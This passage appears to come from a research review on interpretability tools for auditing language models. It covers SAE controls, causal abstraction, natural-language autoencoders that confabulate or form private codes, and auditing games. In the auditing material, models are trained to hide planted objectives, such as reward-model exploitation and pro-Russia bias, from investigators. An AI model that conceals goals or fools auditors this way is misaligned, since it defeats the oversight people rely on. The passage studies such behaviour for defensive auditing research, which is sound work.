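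The soft-frozen SAE comes closest to full training, but it is also the least random. Its directions must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. A direction at this limit can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to its starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activations typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so training can still tilt each feature far toward a meaningful direction. Large tilts don't fully explain the result, because raising the limit to 0.95 reduced the largest possible tilt from 0.6 to 0.31, but the causal editing score fell only to 0.68.

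On Llama-3-8B, the causal editing test can hardly distinguish a working SAE from a useless one. The test averages how well an edit changes the intended fact and how well it leaves other facts alone, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. The fully trained SAEs scored only 0.53, and a frozen one that explained none of the variance scored 0.49.

Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from known features. Each activation combined about 20 of 3,200 possible features, and the most common features appeared up to 20,000 times as often as the rarest. They gave SAEs of four designs the correct dictionary size and L0. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but one recovered 43% of the true features while the other three recovered only 7–9%, almost all of them very common ones.

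With these frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, and the rarest half account for less than 1%. Rare features therefore barely affect the score, and training did drop them, at least on artificial data. Features can also be lost when the distribution is even. When every feature was equally common, one popular design still explained 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features.

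### Random values in the network

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did the reverse by training ordinary SAEs on random networks. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. They calculated auto-interpretation scores for 100 features from each SAE.

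For the largest model, the readability scores of the trained and random networks overlapped. Reconstruction was also often similar. For a given model, every SAE had the same dictionary size and 32 active features, so the codes were equally long by the formula in *Interpretability as Compression*. The SAEs therefore produced short, fairly accurate and readable explanations of networks that had learned nothing. Readability scores separated the smallest trained model from its random versions more clearly.

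As a further control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token. Readability fell almost to chance, so the judge was not approving everything. Random networks had looked readable because they received real text.

A simplified model shows how a random network can preserve the structure of its input. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where z lists the strengths of a few active features and D holds their directions. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

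Wx = (WD)z

The same few features are active with the same strengths, and only their directions have changed. An SAE that finds them has found real structure from the text, not anything the network learned. Real networks also have non-linear steps, which seemed to make the data even sparser in small experiments.

A random network still carries information about its prompt, while the dead salmon's brain carried none about the photographs, so the random network is a less strict control. But it suits an auditor, who can already read the prompt. If a feature for the word "password" appears in both the trained and the random network, the auditor learns nothing from it about what the trained network does with passwords.

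Heap and colleagues found one measure that did distinguish trained from random networks: the entropy of each feature's activity across tokens, which shows how widely that activity is spread. A feature that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, while one that fires equally on eight tokens has 3 bits. In trained networks, entropy rose in the later layers, as one would expect if features became more abstract. In random networks it stayed low. Noise also gave high entropy, though, so this measure is useful only together with a test of readability. They also cite earlier studies of chess-playing and one-layer networks in which SAE scores separated trained from random networks well.

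Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, found a much clearer separation between trained and random networks with a practical task. They trained SAEs on the activations of two image models, BiomedParse and DINOv3, for about 910,000 CT and MRI images, and did the same for a copy of BiomedParse with random weights. R² measures reconstruction in the same way as the fraction of variance explained. AUC is the probability that a classifier using the SAE features ranks an image with a given organ above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

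| Network | R² (range over 32 SAEs) | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| BiomedParse | 0.890–0.941 | about 0.82 (best SAE) |
| DINOv3 | 0.649–0.841 | about 0.85 (best SAE) |
| BiomedParse, random weights | 0.587–0.915 | 0.606–0.651 (range) |

The best reconstruction of the random network was more accurate than any reconstruction of DINOv3, but the random network's features were far less useful. Wesp and colleagues scored the readability of features by whether the images that activated them most showed the same organs. The random network's SAEs scored 0.038–0.202, well below DINOv3's 0.356–0.714 but overlapping with BiomedParse's 0.036–0.394.

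The low AUC probably reflects the random network more than its SAEs, since an SAE cannot add anatomical information that the network lacks. A high AUC would not show that the SAE was sound, because in Korznikov and colleagues' experiment, random directions in a trained network predicted concepts almost as well as learned ones. Prediction tests can therefore detect an untrained network but may miss a random dictionary. Reconstruction failed to detect an untrained network, though it did detect a fully random dictionary. A developer who cites either score in a safety case should run controls with both an untrained network and a random dictionary.

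Failing a control discredits the score, but an explanation with a high score may still be correct. Korznikov and colleagues call their results "not a verdict against SAEs", and Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs find nothing extra in trained networks. A feature's description, such as "the model suspects a test", may be correct, but an auto-interpretation score of 0.9 isn't a good reason to believe it. The auditor needs other evidence, such as what happens when the feature is removed.

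### Thousands of perfect circuits

Even when a network has clearly learned something, several incompatible explanations may fit it equally well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this on networks small enough for an exhaustive search. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

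XOR can be computed in several ways. One algorithm checks that at least one input is true and that the two inputs are not both true. Another checks whether the first input is true without the second, or the second without the first. Both algorithms always give the same answer, but their intermediate steps differ, so it makes sense to ask which one a network uses.

Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits by deleting everything outside a candidate and checking whether the candidate alone still computed XOR perfectly. They found 85 that did. They then listed the logic gates that each neuron in a circuit might represent, given its activations. The circuits had an average of 536 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in all.

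They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms and looking for neurons that could hold their intermediate values. They tested each match by copying those neurons' activations from one input to another and checking whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with a combined total of 159 different ways to assign their intermediate values to neurons.

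The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. When the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had only one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. This gives some hope that language models, which have to do many things with the same neurons, also have fewer explanations. But in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

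### When the map does the work

Copying activations between inputs is the central test of *causal abstraction*, a framework for deciding whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. In large networks, an intermediate value of the algorithm may be spread across many neurons. Researchers therefore train an *alignment map*, a reversible function that rewrites the activation so that the value has its own coordinates. They swap those coordinates between two inputs and then reverse the map. The score is the share of swaps after which the network's answer matches the algorithm's answer under the same swap.

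*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be any reversible function, this test can't show which algorithm a network uses. Under fairly weak assumptions, some map perfectly matches any network that performs a task to any algorithm for that task. The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations and that every output has an activation that produces it. A sufficiently complex map can then identify the inputs from their activations, compute the algorithm's answer itself, and substitute an activation that produces this answer.

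Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm for completing sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate value, which records the order of the names. With a complex map between the algorithm and the network, it matched language models with random weights 100% of the time, although those models cannot do the task.

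Counting description length properly helps here, because a complex map makes the explanation longer. Simpler maps were also more informative in the experiment. As a model with 410 million parameters learned the task, a linear map's score roughly followed the model's own performance, while the most complex map scored almost perfectly from the start. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly, which offers some support for linear maps. But Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much added complexity a given gain in accuracy justifies. Researchers had the same argument about probes, and none of the proposed answers, including description length, settled it.

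Simple maps can mislead too. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers. A natural hypothesis is that the model stores whether to carry a one. If so, replacing the stored "carry" with "no carry" in 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. The researchers found a linear map that passed this test well, but it had joined two unrelated directions.

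A simplified version needs only two numbers. Let c be +1 when the sum requires a carry and −1 when it doesn't, and suppose that nothing later in the network uses c. Let s be a direction that adds 10 to the answer for each unit, normally at 0. Now define new coordinates:

u = c

v = s − c/2

For 27 + 64, u is 1 and v is −½. Replacing u with −1, its value in a sum without a carry, while keeping v fixed makes s = v + u/2 = −1, so the answer drops by 10. The swap has exactly the predicted effect even though the network never uses c, because the coordinates connect c to s.

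Sutter and colleagues tested whether Llama used the two dimensions they had found by removing them. Accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. This is strong evidence that the model hardly uses the two dimensions they found, but not proof, because networks sometimes compensate for a missing part. The map that created the illusion was only slightly more complex than a rotation. Limiting complexity rules out the most extreme false matches, but a short explanation can still pass a causal test and be wrong about the mechanism.

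### Whether the shortest rival wins

Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity could not single out one explanation in their networks, and they doubt that Occam's razor alone will solve the problem. Even if the shortest explanation is the best single guess, it may be very unlikely to be right when it has many rivals. Suppose each extra bit of length halves an explanation's prior probability, and one explanation is 5 bits shorter than each of 1,000 rivals that fit equally well. If exactly one of the 1,001 is true, the shortest is 32 times as probable as any single rival, but its overall probability is only 32/1,032, or about 3%. It would have to be about 14 bits shorter than the others to reach 95%.

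Sometimes more than one rival explanation is true. Suppose a model has two separate routes for hiding information from its user, and either is enough by itself. The shortest adequate explanation describes only one, and a developer who removed that route would find that the model still hid information. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this *overdetermination* and recommends more targeted interventions, such as removing parts in combination. Its recommendation to prefer minimal explanations addresses a different problem, *underspecification*, where the observations are too limited to choose between explanations.

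Méloux and colleagues also consider the reply that an explanation needn't be unique as long as it helps people predict and control the network. This is reasonable for an auditor looking for leads, who can try interventions suggested by any of the rival explanations. It is riskier in a safety case, because explanations that agree on every tested input can still disagree on a new one. Sutter and colleagues' complex map had low accuracy when they tested it on names that weren't in its training data. If two explanations predict different results for a new input or after part of the network is deleted, an auditor can test those predictions directly instead of comparing the explanations' lengths.

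## Text explanations trained to reconstruct activations

The experiments on rival circuits compared finished explanations. With the natural-language autoencoder (NLA), which Anthropic published in May 2026, researchers can study how explanations change as their reconstruction scores improve. An NLA describes activations in English, and its training rewards descriptions from which a second model can reconstruct the activation. The reward does not depend on whether the descriptions are true, so researchers can check them against the original text at intervals during training to see whether they become more accurate as reconstruction improves.

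### From an activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build an NLA from copies of the model they want to explain. The original model, called the target, stays frozen. They take activations from one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through, and rescale each to length 1.

The first copy, the *verbalizer*, turns an activation into text. The researchers give it a prompt that contains a placeholder token and instructions to describe a vector. A language model normally converts each token into a list of numbers before the first layer. The researchers replace the placeholder's list with the activation, and the verbalizer then writes a few short paragraphs.

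The second copy, the *reconstructor*, keeps only the layers up to the one under study. It processes the verbalizer's text, and a final linear step converts its activation at the last token into an estimate of the original activation. It never receives the original passage, so its estimate can depend only on the text and on what it has learned about activations in general.

Without further training, the copies produce nonsense, because the verbalizer has never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore give both copies a *warm start*. They cut passages of text at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 for the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to produce Claude's answer from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from Claude's answer. Claude sees only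 the passage, so its answers are guesses about what the target model is computing. After the warm start, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is about 0.3–0.4.

Reinforcement learning then trains the verbalizer. In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation, and the reconstructor predicts the activation from each. If the squared errors are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4, training makes the second explanation more likely and the first less likely, regardless of their content. Training also updates the reconstructor's weights to reduce its error on the same explanations. A penalty for drifting too far from the warm-start model helps keep the text readable. The FVE rises by a roughly constant amount with each doubling of training steps and ends between 0.6 and 0.8.

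The warm start is essential for readability. In some early runs without it, the text degenerated into gibberish while the FVE went on rising.

### Better compression at a fixed length

The verbalizer's output is strictly limited to under 500 tokens for Claude models and about 150 in the experiments on smaller open models. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a 150-token message can carry at most about 2,340 bits. The limit stays fixed during training, so an NLA whose FVE rises from 0.35 to 0.7 has cut its error by more than half within the same length limit. If better compression made explanations more trustworthy, more of their statements should be true at the end of training than at the beginning.

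Description length also counts the decoder, which here is a reconstructor with billions of parameters that is still being trained. The test therefore measures the two models together, and some of the gain in compression may come from the reconstructor making better use of the same text.

### What improves during training and what gets worse

The explanations do become more informative as FVE rises. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs on Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and tested on five tasks whether the explanations revealed information that the activations probably contained, such as a user's occupation when the context gave it away. Scores improved on all five tasks, though some gains were small. On one classification task, Opus 4.6's NLA improved only from 83% to 86%. A language model given the original passage would probably do well on all of these tasks, so the scores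 are useful for comparing NLAs but don't show that the explanations reveal anything beyond the prompt.

Over the same training runs, the quality of the writing fell steadily, while the rate of false claims about the passage stayed substantial and roughly flat. The flat rate is surprising because deleting a true claim from an explanation hurt reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, which should have favored true claims in training. But the effect was noisy, and deleting a false claim related to the passage also hurt more than deleting an unrelated one. For example, the NLA named a specific chronicle when describing a passage about Korean historical records that never mentioned it. The name still gave the reconstructor correct information about the passage's subject.

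Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, repeated the training on three open models and used a stricter test of informativeness. They paired passages that share most of their words but give different answers to a question, then had a judge model choose between the two answers after reading an explanation. For example, "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" differ on who lent the book, so an explanation that mentions only the lending of a book doesn't help. They report that the geometric mean of the judge's probability for the right answer rose from 0.60–0.67 after the warm start to 0.68–0.82 late in training. Showing the judge an explanation of the other passage in the pair also misled it much more than before. The explanations had become more specific, which made correct ones more useful but also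 made wrong ones more harmful.

A second judge split each explanation into separate claims and compared them with the passage, skipping predictions about later text and claims about the model's hidden computation. In the NLAs that Anthropic released for four open models, the passage contradicted or failed to support between 76% and 93% of the claims. Yet a judge using the same explanations could pick the passage's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. One passage gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation from a Qwen NLA contained three conflicting names, with the surnames Ellis, Gellell and Ellzell. All three are wrong, but the last two share several letters with Grizzell, and the explanation correctly conveys that the passage gives someone's real name.

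Lek and colleagues found that confabulation and writing defects rose together with FVE. They combined the two in an index:

index = ½ × (false-claim rate ÷ its starting value) + ½ × (writing defects ÷ their starting value)

Across the checkpoints of each training run, the correlation between this index and FVE was 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus. These correlations are weaker evidence of a problem than they seem, because any two quantities that both rise during training will be correlated, whether or not one causes the other. Writing defects also probably account for most of the index's rise. The false-claim rate rose by at most 11 percentage points, while explanations gained 0.7 to 1.0 defects each. If false claims went from 73% to 84% and defects from 0.7 to 1.6 per explanation, which are changes of about the reported size, the index would rise from 1 to 1.72, and writing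 defects would account for about nine-tenths of that increase.

This removes much of the apparent conflict with Anthropic's results. If the false-claim rate stays flat while the writing gets worse, as in the Claude NLAs, the index still goes up. It doesn't explain why false claims became more common in the open models. *Some observations about NLA explanations* (2026) notes that the open-model NLAs mostly describe surface qualities of the text. It suggests that the Claude NLAs seem better because Claude is a more capable verbalizer and because Anthropic trained them with a different, unpublished reinforcement-learning algorithm. The studies also used different passages, length limits and judges, so nobody can yet say which difference matters most.

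Better reconstruction may not require worse writing. Anthropic's recipe takes the logarithm of the error before calculating the reward. In informal experiments without the logarithm, training was slower, but the writing was substantially better at the same fraction of variance explained (FVE).

### Starting from false statements

In an experiment cited by Lek and colleagues, Zhang and Turner tested how much the result depends on Claude's guesses. They trained NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's code and changed only the warm-start text.

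In the first version, every guess ended with a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed. The verbalizer learned to end its explanations the same way, but the sentence disappeared within the first 100 of about 780 reinforcement-learning steps. In another version, Claude used metaphors to work a love of Carthage into its descriptions. Only 9% of explanations still mentioned Carthage after 100 steps, and 0.6% after 200. A length limit removes this one kind of falsehood because a statement that is the same for every activation gives the reconstructor no information and takes up tokens that could carry some.

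For the third version, the researchers asked Claude for false statements related to each passage, so the falsehoods varied with the passage. A judge then rated claims from the finished NLAs as plausible if they were true of the passage, and gave credit for partly true ones.

| Text for the warm start | Final FVE | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
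| Claude's ordinary guesses | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Claude's false statements | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs have the same length limit and almost the same reconstruction fidelity, but one makes plausible claims roughly eleven times as often as the other. This is close to the ideal comparison between explanations that are otherwise equal, and it shows that length and reconstruction fidelity together hardly constrain whether the text is true. In the ordinary NLA, plausibility fell by almost two-thirds as reconstruction improved.

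False text can work so well partly because it still gets the last token right. Even when Claude was supposed to make everything up, it almost always quoted the end of the passage correctly, and the final paragraph of an explanation, which describes the last token, contributes most to the reconstruction. An NLA that started from final paragraphs alone reached an FVE of 0.67. The false statements were also systematically related to the truth. One passage advertised a workshop on *arpilleras*, a Latin American textile art. Claude wrote that they came from Portuguese fishing villages and that the workshop required silk and glue. Every detail is wrong, but a reader would still guess that the passage was about a craft.

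In a quick follow-up, the warm start trained the verbalizer to quote the last 64 tokens of the passage. The verbalizer quoted badly, and the FVE began at only 0.19. Reinforcement learning raised it to 0.67, the same as a new baseline run. The resulting explanations read like imitations of the passage, sometimes with the right theme but with invented details. Ordinary guesses, deliberate falsehoods, isolated final paragraphs and imitation quotations all led to an FVE between 0.67 and 0.70.

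Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE of 0.61, but the passage supported 64% of its claims about themes, 28% of those about named people or things, and 24% of those about details. Comparisons between models are rough, since some models' activations may be harder to reconstruct than others'. Even so, an auditor who chose between these NLAs by FVE would choose the one that is wrong far more often. Zhang and Turner used one small model and a fifth as many documents as Anthropic, so the size of the effect could differ elsewhere.

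### Changing one claim at a time

Researchers can also change a particular statement in an explanation to test whether the reconstruction depends on it. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, did this for 1,517 claims in explanations from the released Qwen NLA. A language model replaced each claim with a false alternative and left the rest unchanged. Dingeto then ran the reconstructor on both versions and compared the scores, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The original explanations averaged 0.84.

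Only 2.1% of the changes lowered the score by more than 0.05. The figure was 1.6% at a threshold of 0.10 and 4.2% at 0.02. These are lower bounds, because the test is not very sensitive. In a control, a similar method detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. The result also depends on careful editing. An earlier editing model often rewrote the surrounding text as well, which made about seven times as many claims appear to matter.

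The reconstruction score seems to come from the general meaning of the explanation. Explanations kept 89% of their score after paraphrasing but only 4% after Dingeto masked the content words. Simple probes also recovered specific facts from the activations only about a third as well as the general topic. This suggests that some confabulation comes from Anthropic's warm-start prompt, which invites Claude to quote specific examples from the passage. The verbalizer learns to include specifics and has to invent them when the activation doesn't contain them.

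*Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, a forum post from July 2026, seems to contradict this result. Its author trained an NLA on Qwen3.6-27B and found that, on average, replacing all the names, numbers and quotations in an explanation at once lowered the FVE by 0.22, while rewriting the topics and style lowered it by only 0.07. Both results could be right. If four names in an explanation all suggest American software companies, changing one leaves three that still suggest them, but changing all four removes the information. The replacements also sometimes altered the topic, as when Bing Maps was replaced with a payment service.

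About 90% of the specifics in that NLA's explanations were unsupported by the passage, yet together they carried much of the information. Training then continued for 800 steps with a second reward for the share of names and numbers that also appear in the passage. This share rose from 0.12 to 0.42, while the FVE barely changed, from 0.413 to 0.419. In this experiment, good reconstruction did not require false details, and the original reward simply did not penalize them. But the second reward checks only for matching strings, so an explanation could earn it by putting the right names into a false statement. It also needs a source text to compare with, and no such text exists for claims about what a model intends.

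### Private codes

In the released NLA, most false details had little effect when changed one at a time. Dingeto found a more worrying pattern in small networks trained on artificial stories. Each story filled five slots in a template: a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. Dingeto took the activation after the first three had appeared and before the last two, so the correct description was known exactly.

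One story was about Mia, a forest and a compass, but the verbalizer wrote that Mia was at the market with a mirror, went on to paint, and found a shell. The reconstructor scored 0.94 from this text. The table shows how much the score fell when Dingeto changed each word.

| Word in the explanation | True of the story? | Fall in score when changed |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | Yes | 0.01 |
| market | No | 0.10 |
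| mirror | No | 0.11 |
| paint | No | 0.14 |
| shell | No | 0.00 |

The reconstruction depends on three false words and hardly on the true one. Training had produced a code between the verbalizer and the reconstructor in which these words did not have their ordinary meaning. Such codes appeared in all five standard training runs. Dingeto confirmed that they were private by substituting a reconstructor trained without the verbalizer's output. With the substitute, the share of words in the coded slots that mattered to the reconstruction fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23, while true words that had mattered before still did.

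Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in the Claude NLAs by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. These changes lowered the FVE only slightly, which is good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording or order. But a code that uses "market" to mean a forest could survive translation, because *marché* still means "market". Ruling out this kind of code would require changing the content or substituting an independent reconstructor, as Dingeto did. Nobody has shown that large NLAs use such codes, and Dingeto's networks were tiny, with a very limited vocabulary.

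Dingeto's remedy changes the target model instead of the NLA. During the target's training, extra linear outputs are trained to predict chosen facts from its activations, which keeps those facts easy to extract. NLAs trained on the artificial-story models then produced explanations that gave the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and the codes disappeared. On Pythia-160M, a real language model, the share of the verbalizer's words that were correct rose from 0.06 to 0.44. The benefit covers only the facts the developer chose in advance, and most of it disappears within a few hundred steps if training continues without the extra outputs.

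On the same model, Dingeto tested edits meant to deceive an auditor, replacing a true word in an explanation with whichever false word gave the best reconstruction. This avoided about 87% of the drop in reconstruction score that a random false word caused. An auditor who relied on the score to detect false words would miss most of these edits. A separate probe on the activation ranked true words above false ones 95% of the time if the target had received the extra training, but 51% of the time, no better than chance, if it hadn't.

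### Four directions

Lek and colleagues looked for a different flaw in the reward. Squared error depends only on the average of the activations that fit an explanation, and adding useful information to the explanation can leave this average unchanged.

Their example has four equally likely activations: right (1, 0), left (−1, 0), up (0, 1) and down (0, −1). The reconstructor must guess a vector u of length 1. If μ is the average of the activations that remain possible after reading the explanation, then

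expected squared error = 2 − 2 μ · u

and the best possible guess gives 2 − 2‖μ‖.

With no explanation, the four directions average to zero and the error is 2. If the verbalizer correctly writes that the activation is horizontal, it rules out two of the four directions, which is one bit of information. But right and left also average to zero, so the error is still 2 and the reward doesn't increase. Correctly writing "right or up" also supplies one bit, but those two directions average to (½, ½), which has a length of 0.71, so the error falls to 0.59 and the reward increases.

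The proposed solution, called Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the explanation. Suppose the true activation points right, at (1, 0), and the noisy copy is (0.55, 0.5), which is about equally close to right and up. Without an explanation, the best estimate is a compromise at about (0.48, 0.41), with a squared error of 0.44. With the explanation "horizontal", the reconstructor can rule out up, and its estimate moves to (0.91, 0). The error falls to 0.008, so the explanation now earns a reward.

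Flow-NLA repeats this at many noise levels, from almost pure noise to almost none, and adds up the errors in predicting the noise. In the example, "horizontal" improves the total by about log 2, or one bit, which is the information the explanation contains. In general, the reward is a lower bound, up to a constant, on the log-probability of the activation given the text. This log-probability corresponds to L(D | H), the second part of the two-part message in minimum description length. Ordinary squared error also corresponds to a message length, but only if we assume that the possible activations cluster around one direction. Flow-NLA therefore comes closer to optimizing compression than squared error does.

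It also produced fewer false claims. The behavior score in this table measures how well a judge can predict from the explanation whether the target model will answer, refuse or ask for clarification.

| Target model | Training | Classification accuracy | Behavior score (out of 100) | False or unsupported claims | Writing defects per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard | 79.7% | 74.9 | 83.7% | 1.63 |
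| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 72.9 | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Standard | 84.2% | 82.4 | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 84.8 | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Standard | 77.5% | 73.6 | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 69.6 | 72.8% | 0.75 |

The rate of false claims fell by 9 to 17 percentage points with little overall loss of useful information. This is the best evidence from NLAs that a better measure of compression can accompany more truthful explanations. But most claims were still false or unsupported, and Flow-NLA mainly kept the rate of false claims from rising above its level after the warm start.

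The four-directions argument doesn't explain the improvement either. Suppose a verbalizer always swaps "left" and "right" when it describes an activation's direction. The reconstructor will learn the reversed meanings and make perfect guesses under either reward. Flow-NLA rewards information that squared error ignores, but it rewards true and false descriptions of that information equally. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that their reward can still favor unsupported wording, and that other differences between the runs limit how much of the improvement they can attribute to the new reward.

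### Identifying an activation and describing it

All these rates are for claims that someone can check against the passage. Auditors care more about claims such as "the model suspects a test", and nobody knows how often those are false. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that reconstruction cannot validate such claims even in principle.

Suppose an explanation has two parts. The first is that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second is that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part identifies the activation and may be all the reconstructor needs. The second describes what the activation does. If we replaced the second part with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as far as the new words changed the reconstruction, and it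 might not change at all. An explanation can therefore score well even if it is wrong about what the activation does.

An intervention could distinguish between the two descriptions. If the activation softens bad news, weakening it should make the model blunter. Changing a descriptive word in an NLA explanation can also change the model's behavior, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used such edits to steer Opus 4.6. Šekrst and Geld argue that these edits show only that the new word corresponds to a different activation. The evidence about what that activation does came from observing the model's output after the edit.

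The argument is right about what the score can establish, and the private codes are an extreme example, but it doesn't show that descriptions of a model's thinking are usually false. Šekrst and Geld suggest using the false-claim rate for checkable statements as a lower bound on the rate for uncheckable ones. That may be too pessimistic, because claims about themes in the Opus 4.6 NLA were right far more often than claims about details, and "the model suspects a test" is more like a theme. But no one has measured the rate for uncheckable statements, so an auditor shouldn't assume it is lower.

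They also propose reporting the two parts separately and marking a description as a hypothesis until it passes an intervention test. An auditor could edit the descriptive part, run the reconstructor on both versions, and add the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activations. If the reconstructions are the same, the score doesn't support the description. If they differ, the auditor can see whether the model's behavior changes as the description predicts. This test takes little compute, but it shares a weakness that Šekrst and Geld point out in Anthropic's own steering experiments. Adding a vector that means "even numbers are penalized" may affect the model much as a sentence in its prompt would, so the resulting behavior doesn't show that the original activation was a belief about rewards.

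### How Anthropic reads the explanations

In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that explanations can be wrong about the model's reasoning as well as about the passage. They look for themes instead of relying on single claims, and try to confirm a finding by other methods before fully trusting it. They also give more weight to claims that recur. When they ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on the last ten tokens of a passage, claims that appeared at several positions were more likely to be true.

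The figures for themes and details support the first habit. Recurrence is weaker evidence than it looks, because neighboring activations have a lot in common and the same verbalizer describes them all. A verbalizer that has learned to write "market" for forests will probably repeat the error across neighboring activations. Confirmation by other methods is the most reliable of the three, and Anthropic's researchers have used it to support their case studies. Šekrst and Geld object that such confirmation is least available where it matters most, because auditors have no independent record of a hidden goal in a model in ordinary use. An auditor can still sometimes test for behavior that such a goal would produce, for instance by changing the prompt. Used this way, as a source of leads, NLAs have helped automated investigators find a hidden motive that researchers had planted.

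None of these habits deals with omissions. An FVE of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that a model may be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger for a planted backdoor. Auditors also have to choose which parts of a long transcript to explain, because at about 500 tokens per activation, explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript would produce around five million tokens, too many to read in practice.

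## Auditing games with planted behaviors

An NLA can reconstruct an activation well even when its reader learns nothing about the model or gets the wrong idea of it. Auditing games test what the reader concludes. Because researchers planted the behavior, they can count how often an investigator finds it with and without a tool.

The resulting uplift depends on several steps that description length, reconstruction and readability do not measure. The investigator has to choose which activations to look at, spot a relevant statement among hundreds of irrelevant ones, and turn it into a hypothesis worth testing.

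### One hidden objective

The best-known game comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks and colleagues. They trained a version of Claude to exploit errors in *reward models*, the programs that grade a language model's answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents about a University of Oxford study, which listed 52 things that reward models supposedly prefer, such as recipes with chocolate and answers that don't tell people to see a doctor. They then trained it to act on 47 of these preferences while hiding why. To win, an investigator had to find the motive behind the odd behaviors, not just the behaviors. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four human teams found it.

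People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) replaced the teams with a language-model agent that could chat with the target, use interpretability tools and search the training data. The agent won 13% of the time under realistic conditions. It tended to fixate on its early ideas. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Both figures may be too high for an unfamiliar target, because Anthropic used the same game while developing the agent.

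Winning depended on interpretability tools and the training-data search. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that agents could succeed with an SAE trained on data that included the invented Oxford documents, but failed with one trained on text without them. The first SAE may have been little more than a complicated way to search for incriminating text, and a developer that has all the training data can search it directly. If a motive arose without any documents describing it, an SAE might have no feature for it.

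### AuditBench

A game with one target can't show which tools work in general. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues made versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 behaviors. One version subtly favors Russia's interests in policy discussions, another invents citations on AI safety, and another gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback.

The researchers planted each behavior by training models on either example conversations or 40,000 invented documents describing the behavior. The resulting models often revealed the behavior when asked, so the researchers also trained them to conceal it. The lighter training had models imitate answers that did not reveal the behavior. The stronger training used a method called KTO, which also penalized answers that revealed it. Combining 14 behaviors, two planting methods and two kinds of concealment training produced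 56 models.

The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It worked until it had written 25,000 tokens and then submitted ten guesses. Sheshadri and colleagues tested it in 13 configurations, one with chat alone and 12 that each added a different tool. They ran each configuration 16 times on each of the 56 models, for 896 runs per configuration.

Four of the tools were black-box:

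- *Prefilling* forces the target to begin its answer with words the agent chooses.
- *User sampling* makes the target write the user's next message instead of its own.
- *Text completion* has the target continue a piece of raw text, with no conversation around it.
- The fourth gives the agent reports from Petri, an automated auditor that had already held hundreds of test conversations with the target.

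The researchers also built *scaffolded* versions of the first three, in which a helper model writes up to 100 varied prompts and returns all the results at once.

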